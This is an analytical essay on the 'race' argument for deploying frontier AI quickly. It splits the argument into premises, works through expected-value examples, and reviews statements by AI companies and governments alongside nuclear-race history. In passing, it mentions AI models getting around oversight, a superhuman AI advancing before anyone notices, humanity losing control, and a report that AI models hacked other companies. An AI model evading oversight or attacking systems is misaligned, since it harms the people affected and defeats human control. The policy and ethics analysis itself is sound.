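# Arguments for deploying AI quickly, and who bears the risk

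## The argument for fast deployment, premise by premise

The competitive deployment argument is that the benefits of artificial intelligence, and what rivals would do if a developer held back, justify building or releasing it quickly. AI companies give this as a reason for training increasingly powerful models that they themselves consider risky. Politicians and lobbyists use it to oppose regulation, and an article in Lawfare collects American examples that cite competition with China.

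The argument mixes claims that need quite different evidence. The claim that AI will cure diseases is scientific, and the claim that a competitor would press ahead regardless is strategic. The claim that one group is entitled to expose another to danger is moral, so forecasts can't settle it.

### Background and terms

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise reserves the term for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Lawmakers tend to want a definition that is easier to check. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing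 power is only a stand-in for capability, and the law requires a yearly review of the definition.

Training produces a model by feeding a network large amounts of data and adjusting the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Deployment means putting the model into use, either within the company or by releasing it to customers or the public. California law uses the word only for making a model available to third parties, though it also requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first within the companies that build them. Holding back a public release therefore does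 not remove all the danger, and a company can still develop models quickly while it does so.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 deaths counts as five expected deaths, the same as five certain deaths, although either 500 people die or nobody does.

The counterfactual is what would happen if a given actor did not deploy. A company that claims credit for every life its model saves ignores the counterfactual, because some of those people would have survived with a competitor's model or with no model at all.

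An external risk falls on people other than those who decide to take it and profit from it. Pollution is a familiar example. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models companies that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A company in that position has reason to go faster than it would if it bore all of the danger, even when everyone in it is honest about the odds.

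In this debate, catastrophic risk usually means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, but definitions vary enormously. California sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set it at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

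### The premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this.

1. The benefits are large.
2. Delay forfeits them.
3. A rival will go ahead anyway.
4. The rival's success would be worse.
5. Going fast adds less risk than it gains.

Conclusion: going fast is justified.

According to premise 2, benefits are lost when a technology arrives later than it could have. "Forfeits" is a strong word for this, because a drug that arrives a year late still treats everyone who falls ill afterwards. Only the people who needed it during that year lose the benefit for good. Sandberg (2018) distinguishes several ways speed can be valuable: it can produce more instances of a good thing in a given period, free up time for other uses, or make one event happen before another. The last can matter most, since a vaccine that arrives after the epidemic has lost nearly all its value. A better translation tool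 that arrives a year late has lost only about a year of its value.

Premise 3, the rivalry claim, is that a competitor will build or release the technology anyway, so restraint achieves little or does harm. This is a counterfactual, and people often state it with more certainty than they could have. Premise 4 is that the rival's success would be worse, but it leaves out for whom. Premise 5 requires measuring the risk and the gain in the same units. The relevant risk is the one that speed *adds*, which may be much smaller or much larger than the technology's total risk.

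Suppose all five are true. What follows is that the total gains from going fast exceed the total losses. To get from there to "justified" takes a further premise, which the argument's supporters usually leave unstated:

6. Those exposed may be made to bear the risk because the total comes out positive.

Economists have a similar, formal idea called the compensation test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Premise 6 differs from the other five because even a perfect forecast of benefits, rivals' actions and accidents would not settle it.

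### Five versions of the argument

Hardly anyone uses all the premises at once, and an objection that sinks one version can miss another completely.

**Benefit alone.** This version uses premises 1, 2 and 5 and involves no rival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. His simplest calculation compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without the technology with 1,400 years with it, which is what people would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is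 true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That number comes from counting only people now alive and comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Once waiting is an option, Bostrom must weigh the deaths during the wait against the risk that safety work removes. For many settings, the best choice in the models is to build quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The surgery comparison also assumes premise 6, because the patient who chooses an operation is the same person it may save or kill.

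**Company against company.** This version depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, and "worse" means worse for the company. Gan describes an industry objection to proposals for restraint, which is that a company that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival. This convincingly explains why companies race, but it doesn't fully justify racing. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their field, pointed out in a 2023 essay for Time that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if it matters a great deal to investors and staff. Persuading the public therefore requires a reason from one of the other versions.

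The rivalry claim supports a rule that binds every company at least as well as it supports fast deployment. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only part of the way. That partial slowing is a weaker result than the usual claim that rivals would not slow down at all, although Gan notes that their response depends on how the market rewards the winner.

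**State against state.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this version of the argument, reconstruct it from four assumptions. First, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, is feasible soon. Second, anyone who controls AGI before their competitors do gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Third, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage. Fourth, some other state is racing to build AGI, or is likely to. Early access to AGI's benefits is only a supporting reason. They also distinguish a self-interested form of the argument, in which racing is good for the nation, from a moral form, in which that nation's victory is better for the world. Only the moral form gives people in other countries a reason to accept the danger.

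The strategic argument for racing can be set out as payoffs for two states. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a shared race is more dangerous than this, so they cut its payoff from 2 to 1. But they say only the order of the numbers matters, and the order hasn't changed, so the dilemma remains. Racing against a rival who is certain to race would be a mistake only if a shared race were worse than letting the rival race alone. They mention that human extinction might be worse than a rival's dominance, but set the point aside. Their stronger objection is that the rival is not certain to race, and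 that one's own conduct affects whether it does.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, challenge premise 5. They argue that a race could leave the rival ahead, start a war, or end with people losing control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter who was winning. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would test the rivalry claim before relying on it. Lifland would pause AI research, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if negotiation failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race regardless.

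**The careful developer who must stay at the front.** In this version, premise 4 is true because the rival is less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this benevolent preemption: an actor believes that its rivals have worse safety measures and that the danger will therefore be greater if it isn't first. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered similar reasoning earlier, in *Against Utilitarianism*. He imagines George, a chemist opposed to chemical warfare, who learns that if he refuses a job in a weapons laboratory, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with greater zeal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) considers the AI equivalent, "if we don't build this, someone else will", and replies, following Williams, that comparing the two outcomes leaves out integrity, because it matters who does the building. This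 reply accepts premises 3 and 4 for the sake of argument and disputes what follows from them.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more elaborate version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a company at the front shows that careful practices are possible and puts pressure on others to copy them. He denies that the aim is to rush to safe AI before others reach unsafe AI, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Premise 5 then depends on whether the spread of careful practices outweighs the added speed.

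This reasoning has a further problem when several companies use it. Grace's essay in Time describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and would do it less carefully. Bob may be thinking the same. If each company believes it is the most careful, at most one is right, but all of them deploy quickly.

**Learning by releasing early.** The last version reverses premise 5 alone, claiming that speed makes AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that safety research needs capable models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing AI also slows safety work. This supports building models quickly but not necessarily releasing them, since a company can study a model without selling it. The case for release is that perhaps only real use will reveal a model's faults. The *International AI Safety Report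 2026* gives this some support, finding that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

But learning from a release helps most when the developer can act on what it learns, and the same report notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Speed also leaves less time for learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the value of capable models is instead a reason to slow down. On this view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so Amodei favors pacing, which means deliberately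 slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

### Why premises 2 and 3 pull against each other

Premise 2 is that people lose the technology's benefits if this company waits. Premise 3 is that someone else will deliver the technology in that case, but if so, most of its benefits arrive anyway.

The premises about rivalry and the harm of delay cannot both apply at full strength to one company's decision. Suppose a company is considering a delay of *D* months, and a rival would release an equivalent model after *m* months. The public goes without such a model for whichever period is shorter. When *m* is small, the rivalry claim is strong, but the public loses little from the delay. When *m* is longer than *D*, the public loses as much as the argument claims, but no rival releases an equivalent model during the delay, so the company's restraint does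 postpone public access.

A defender can reduce the conflict between the premises in a few ways. The rival's model might be less useful, more expensive, or available in fewer countries. Two suppliers might serve more people than one. Or the rival's release might be uncertain, so that each premise holds with some probability. These replies are reasonable, but each weakens one premise to make room for the other. The defender cannot claim both that one company's restraint would forfeit the whole benefit of AI and that it would change nothing.

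Amodei in fact says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Using "or" is the sound way to combine the two. In the second case, the loss comes mostly from who holds the technology, so the argument depends on premise 4 instead of premises 1 and 2, and the promise of curing diseases no longer supports it.

### A worked example

Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, and six months of further safety work would remove a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that kills one million people. Releasing the model now would save 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 lives and cause 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths in expectation, for an expected net gain of 5,000 lives. The net gain would be positive at any accident probability below 0.6 per cent.

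If a rival will release an equally useful model after one month, and two such models save no more people than one, then releasing now saves only 1,000 lives, because patients get the benefit from the second month on either way. The break-even probability drops from 0.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is the figure in the example, so the answer depends on whether the two models' risks add together.

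The risks from the two releases add up if each model could fail in its own way, because the early release adds a danger that the rival's model doesn't have. They overlap if both models share a flaw that either release would trigger. In that case, the early release doesn't change whether the accident happens and brings it forward by a month at most. The rival may also react to an early release in ways that raise or lower the risk, and the table gives invented figures for both reactions.

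| Situation | Lives saved by releasing now | Change in expected deaths | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6,000 | 1,000 more | 5,000 ahead |
| Rival in one month, separate risks | 1,000 | 1,000 more | Even |
| Rival in one month, one shared flaw | 1,000 | None | 1,000 ahead |
| Separate risks, and the rival responds by skipping tests that would have removed a further 0.05 per cent chance | 1,000 | 1,500 more | 500 behind |
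| Early release keeps a rival model with a 0.3 per cent accident chance off the market | 1,000 | 2,000 fewer | 3,000 ahead |

The bottom row is the careful developer's argument, which depends on the early release *replacing* the rival's dangerous model. If the rival releases anyway, the careful company has added its own risk to the rival's.

Researchers disagree about which row resembles frontier AI. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any company destroys what every company has at stake, so each company's hazard adds to the total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that most of the risks are already present when only the adversary races, which is closer to the shared-flaw row. But they add that if one side races, its adversary becomes more likely to race, which is closer to the skipped-tests row.

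If a catastrophe can happen only once, a company's model adds less than its own full risk to the total. If a rival's model has a probability *r* of ending civilisation and the company's model has an independent probability *p*, the company's model adds *p* × (1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.1 per cent, this is almost equal to *p*. But when *r* is 50 per cent, a model with a 10 per cent risk adds only five percentage points. The more reckless a company believes its rivals to be, the less risk its own model seems to add, which is a good reason for someone else to check its estimate of *r*.

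The accident probability also needs checking. With no rival, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.5 per cent. But with a rival a month behind and separate risks, releasing is better at 0.05 per cent and waiting is better at 0.2 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between tests and real-world risk, so it seems unlikely that anyone could tell those two probabilities apart before release.

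### What a judge has to ask

1. *The benefits are large.* Which benefits come from this model or this release, as opposed to AI in general?
2. *Delay forfeits them.* How many months would the public actually go without, and which benefits would be gone for good at the end of them?
3. *A rival will go ahead anyway.* Who is the rival, how far behind is it, and would it keep the same pace if this actor slowed down or offered an agreement?
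4. *The rival's success would be worse.* Worse for whom, in what way, and would going faster prevent that success or only come before it?
5. *Going fast adds less risk than it gains.* How much risk does the extra speed add once rivals have responded, and who made the estimate?
6. *Those exposed may be made to bear the risk because the total comes out positive.* Who are they, what do they receive, and did anyone ask them?

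## Who has made the argument about AI, and in what form

### OpenAI's founding emails

Sam Altman made the rivalry claim before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

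The email relies on premise 3 (a rival will go ahead anyway) and premise 4 (the rival's success would be worse). It doesn't mention benefits, harm from delay or added risk, and Altman gave no reason why Google would be worse. Even if humanity can't stop AI, a new well-funded competitor might make it arrive sooner, or make Google hurry. A month later Altman wrote that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest future. That is relevant to premise 5 (going fast adds less risk than it gains), but Altman offered it only as an impression.

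By September 2017, premise 4 was causing conflict inside OpenAI. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind. They added that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk the dictator. People who argue for racing to keep power from the wrong person also need to explain who will hold it if they win.

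### Gradual release and the call to pause

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, relies on premise 1 (the benefits are large) and on the version of premise 5 in which releasing models makes AI safer. It barely mentions rivals. OpenAI argued that releasing a series of weaker models gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are low. The company wanted to avoid having only one chance to get it right. It also promised to change its plans if the dangers of release, including the danger of accelerating an unsafe race, outweighed the gains.

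OpenAI didn't really argue for premise 2 (delay forfeits the benefits). It wrote that the upside is too great for society to stop development forever, which is not a reason to release a given model this year instead of next. On premise 6 (the public may be made to bear the risk because the total is positive), it called for public consultation on major decisions, and so at least conceded that a favorable total may not be enough.

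In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected that the argument for gradual release doesn't justify releasing models as fast as possible. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI, by contrast, had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

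Alexander then guessed at the fuller reasoning. If the careful developers are two years ahead, they can use that lead only once, and they would learn more from two years of studying nearly dangerous AI than from two years of studying weak chatbots. So they should race now and slow down later. A second argument is that if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and conspicuous. If they don't, a somewhat superhuman AI might find those improvements itself and leap ahead before anyone notices.

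These arguments are better than the one OpenAI published, but the first works only if the lead lasts and the company slows down at the critical moment. Alexander doubted both, since several competitors had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is closer to the careful developer's version. The company expected AI's impact to be comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and wasn't confident it would go well. It admitted that almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". It argued for building powerful models on the grounds that the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers would need access to such systems. This mainly supports premise 5, and it covers building models but not selling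 them.

Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The signatories dealt with premise 3 by asking everyone to stop together. They also came close to rejecting premise 6 outright, writing that society must not leave such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

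Several replies to the letter appealed to rivalry. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Bill Gates asked who could be made to stop, and whether every country would agree. The computer scientist Andrew Ng relied more on premises 1 and 2, pointing to new uses in education and healthcare that a pause would delay. Timnit Gebru and three fellow researchers criticized the letter without defending speed, objecting that it drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing.

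Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave premise 2 its most extreme form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. His argument, which doesn't depend on there being a rival, is that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing.

The manifesto does not estimate how many deaths a given delay would cause or how many people AI might kill. Without the second estimate, premise 5 is an assumption. The comparison with murder also commits Andreessen to a conclusion he would not want. If withholding a technology is murder because people foreseeably die without it, then releasing one that foreseeably kills people is at least as bad, and the developer has to count both groups.

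### Superintelligence and the free world

In 2024 two long essays shifted the argument towards national power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that automated AI research could quickly turn it into superintelligence. He wanted the United States to get there before China, with a large enough lead to use some of that time for safety. Alexander had reconstructed the same reasoning the year before, but about companies rather than states. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on premises 3, 4 and 5, and hardly at all on claims about curing disease.

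Dario Amodei wrote far more about benefits in his essay that October, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks. He also proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly and denies rivals advanced chips. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. He bases this strategy on premise 4, because he finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate".

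But Amodei weakens premise 2 in the same essay. He says Anthropic talks mostly about risks because market forces make AI's development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, while people can still greatly change the risks. If he is right, the needs of waiting patients give any one company little reason to hurry.

### Governments take up the argument

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Altman had used the same comparison nine years earlier, but for a technology that would belong to the world. The commission wanted the United States to acquire AGI first, so its argument depended on premises 3 and 4. Such a program would give Beijing strong evidence that the United States was racing.

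JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. In submissions to the US government the following month, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri (2025) quotes the speech and both submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

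Vance's first claim, about lost benefits, and his second, about a dangerous rival, support different policies. If authoritarian regimes steal AI, the obvious remedy is better security at AI companies, and a rule requiring it would be regulation.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and treated American dominance as a matter of national security. Its argument therefore used premises 1, 3 and 4. The administration also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective.

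The House of Representatives had just passed something stronger in May 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Its proponents warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Abiri, a law professor, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is a version of premise 5 with no exceptions, in which each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.

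Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the added speed would make the country safer overall. Checking these assumptions is a useful way to test such an argument, because a state law that adds a few weeks of paperwork can't plausibly decide a contest measured in years. Abiri is less cautious when he answers the questions himself. He calls all three assumptions false and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which gives regulation a lot of credit. Even if some rules help innovation, that wouldn't show that any particular AI law does.

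The history of the moratorium suggests that people can easily extend the rivalry claim to other policies. Schmidt used it to oppose a six-month pause in training the largest models. Two years later, politicians were using it to oppose state AI laws in general, including laws on deepfakes and hiring software, which have little to do with who builds AGI first.

### The argument in 2026

Amodei gives the fullest statement of premise 3 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a deal with them.

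Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could spend building AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. He therefore doesn't conclude that democracies should go as fast as possible. In his view, a common legal framework would then manage the race between companies. So he accepts premise 3 for states but thinks law can weaken it for companies. He also worries that regulation may coerce people who doubt the risks and could turn out to be right. People who take the risks seriously and never agreed to run them could make the same complaint, which is the difficulty with premise 6.

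By June, Amodei wanted firmer measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory outside testing of the largest models for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He still argues that democracies must lead, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. By September, he was calling for companies to control the pace of frontier AI development.

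OpenAI had published its own updated plan in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe the incentives around commercial and national competition as "hard to escape", which is softer than Altman's "almost definitely not" of 2015. They want an international organization that can coordinate a slowdown when needed. Their main argument, which concerns premises 1 and 5, is that AI should reach everyone and that spreading power widely is safer than concentrating it. They also say that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, needs AI's help to move quickly enough.

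Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, combined nearly all of these arguments in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He writes that any policy slowing American releases, "even by a month", could seriously endanger American leadership, because companies copy innovations within months and so even a two-month lead is very valuable. But if leads are that short, American companies may lose only a temporary advantage from a month's delay. Zuckerberg also plans to release some models openly, which would let foreign companies use them too. He regards wide use of American models as a form of leadership, but if it is, a rival's access to AI can't be the main danger.

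The essay's boldest claim is on premise 5, where Zuckerberg writes that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger national security problem than any specific issue in its development. One of the issues he discusses is humanity losing control of superintelligence, so the claim needs estimates of both risks, and he gives neither. His general answer is that many competing AI systems, directed by many people, will keep one another in check. Elsewhere he allows that taking longer over new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

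Chan and Ortutay (2026) collected the replies to Zuckerberg's essay in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

### Which benefits, by when and for whom

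| Source | Promised benefits | Date | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Abundance, faster growth, new scientific knowledge | None | All of humanity |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including an end to most cancer and a doubled lifespan | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, which might arrive as early as 2026 | Everyone eventually; perhaps half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years |
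| Altman and Pachocki, 2026 | A "personal AGI", faster science and growth | None for these; AI may do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Everyone on Earth |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | A personal agent and tutor, tools for starting businesses, cures for disease | The tools soon; the cures much sooner than the end of the century | Everyone, with free versions for billions of people |

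Amodei's forecasts are the most specific, and he says they will almost certainly prove wrong in the details. He is also the most open about whether the benefits will be shared. He is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent treatments, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if the gains stayed in rich countries. Unlike a free chatbot, which can reach a poor country at once, a cancer treatment needs clinics and someone to pay for it.

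The dates are mostly estimates of when a technology might exist. How long patients wait for it depends on more than how fast AI companies work. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that system unless governments reform it. He would therefore speed up medical approval while testing AI models more strictly before release. Someone who cares about the harm delay causes can consistently want both, and faster approval would help patients even if a rival built the AI.

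### What the speakers stand to gain

Almost everyone quoted here who argues for building AI has had money or power at stake. In his 2015 email, Altman offered the people working on the project "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes another 2015 proposal, for a pay scheme that would separate income from the work to avoid conflicts of interest. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. In 2023 OpenAI said it had capped shareholders' returns partly so that it wouldn't be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

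Amodei wrote that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year, and that its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge reduces their financial interest but not the influence they have from running a leading company. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's stock market listing would make its average employee worth over $40 million. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement by someone helping to lead the gold rush he describes. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for the computing power Zuckerberg writes about.

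A speaker who profits from claiming that a rival would go ahead may still be right, but their word is weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a claim about a competitor is as likely to be true as false. If a company that profits from the claim would make it 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing the company make it should raise the listener's confidence only from 50 to about 51 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51). If an outsider would make the claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing it from them should raise the listener's confidence to 80 per cent.

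Confidence doesn't fall below 50 per cent in either case. The company's interest isn't evidence against the claim, even though its statement is almost useless as evidence for it. The listener needs another source, which is easy to find for some premises, since anyone can compare the dates on which companies released similar models. Interest matters most where another source is much harder to find, as with a company's estimate of its own model's accident risk, which may depend on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

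Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, but they can be hard to identify. Amodei's proposed testing law would let the government block Anthropic's own models, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and chip controls hurt the Chinese ones. Alexander repeats the writer Brian Chau's suggestion that warning about one's own product is good advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful and the company modest.

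People who argue for slowing down can also stand to gain from it. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI, an AI company that was far behind its competitors and could have used a pause to catch up.

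## Testing the rivalry claim: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

Past races can help test a company's claims about its rivals, because historians have since read both sides' papers. In three nuclear races between 1939 and 1961, Americans argued that a dictatorship would get ahead unless the United States hurried. They were wrong about the German atomic bomb, right about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and badly wrong about Soviet missiles.

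To test a rivalry claim, we can ask who the rival was, what people knew about its progress at the time, what they found out later, and whether the programme changed once the claim had failed. If a programme continues after its rival has dropped out, something other than the rival must be keeping it going.

### The atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of a uranium bomb. The letter's main evidence about Germany was that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over (text in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). It reached Roosevelt in October (Library of Congress, 2020), and little came of it for some time. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States spent $1.8 billion in the last three years of the project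 and only $15 million in the three years before.

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, when the US project was moving from research to production. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work and had assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The Germans did know roughly as much, but they judged a bomb harder and riskier to build than the Americans did. They decided not to give it priority at about the time the United States began its huge industrial effort.

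Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew. Germany had committed earlier, and it could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. By April 1942 its physicists had shown that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Ord admits that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely. But people most feared Hitler having the only bomb, and an American bomb protected against that.

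This is a good defence of the decision in 1942, but it gets weaker every year after that. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while definite doubts remained. His difficulty was that the British failure to find a bomb project didn't prove there wasn't one.

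Failing to see something is still evidence, though, and it is stronger evidence when the thing is hard to hide. The American project employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, so a German equivalent would have been difficult to hide. Suppose the British had started with even odds that Germany was building bombs on an industrial scale, and had a four-in-five chance of noticing if it was. Noticing nothing should have lowered their estimate from 50 to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). A 17 per cent chance of a Nazi bomb might well have justified carrying on, but it doesn't justify telling people that they are probably in a race. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that in February 1944, though by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

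The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 they captured documents in Strasbourg that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Goudsmit had been less certain at the time, and Groves seems not to have been convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment the following spring. If only the rival's surrender counts as proof, the rivalry claim is almost impossible to test while the answer still matters.

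The programme did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear that Germany was out of the race. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he says the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how their work was used. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and had an obvious interest in how the story sounded. Still, the motives he describes are ordinary, and none of them depends on competition with Germany.

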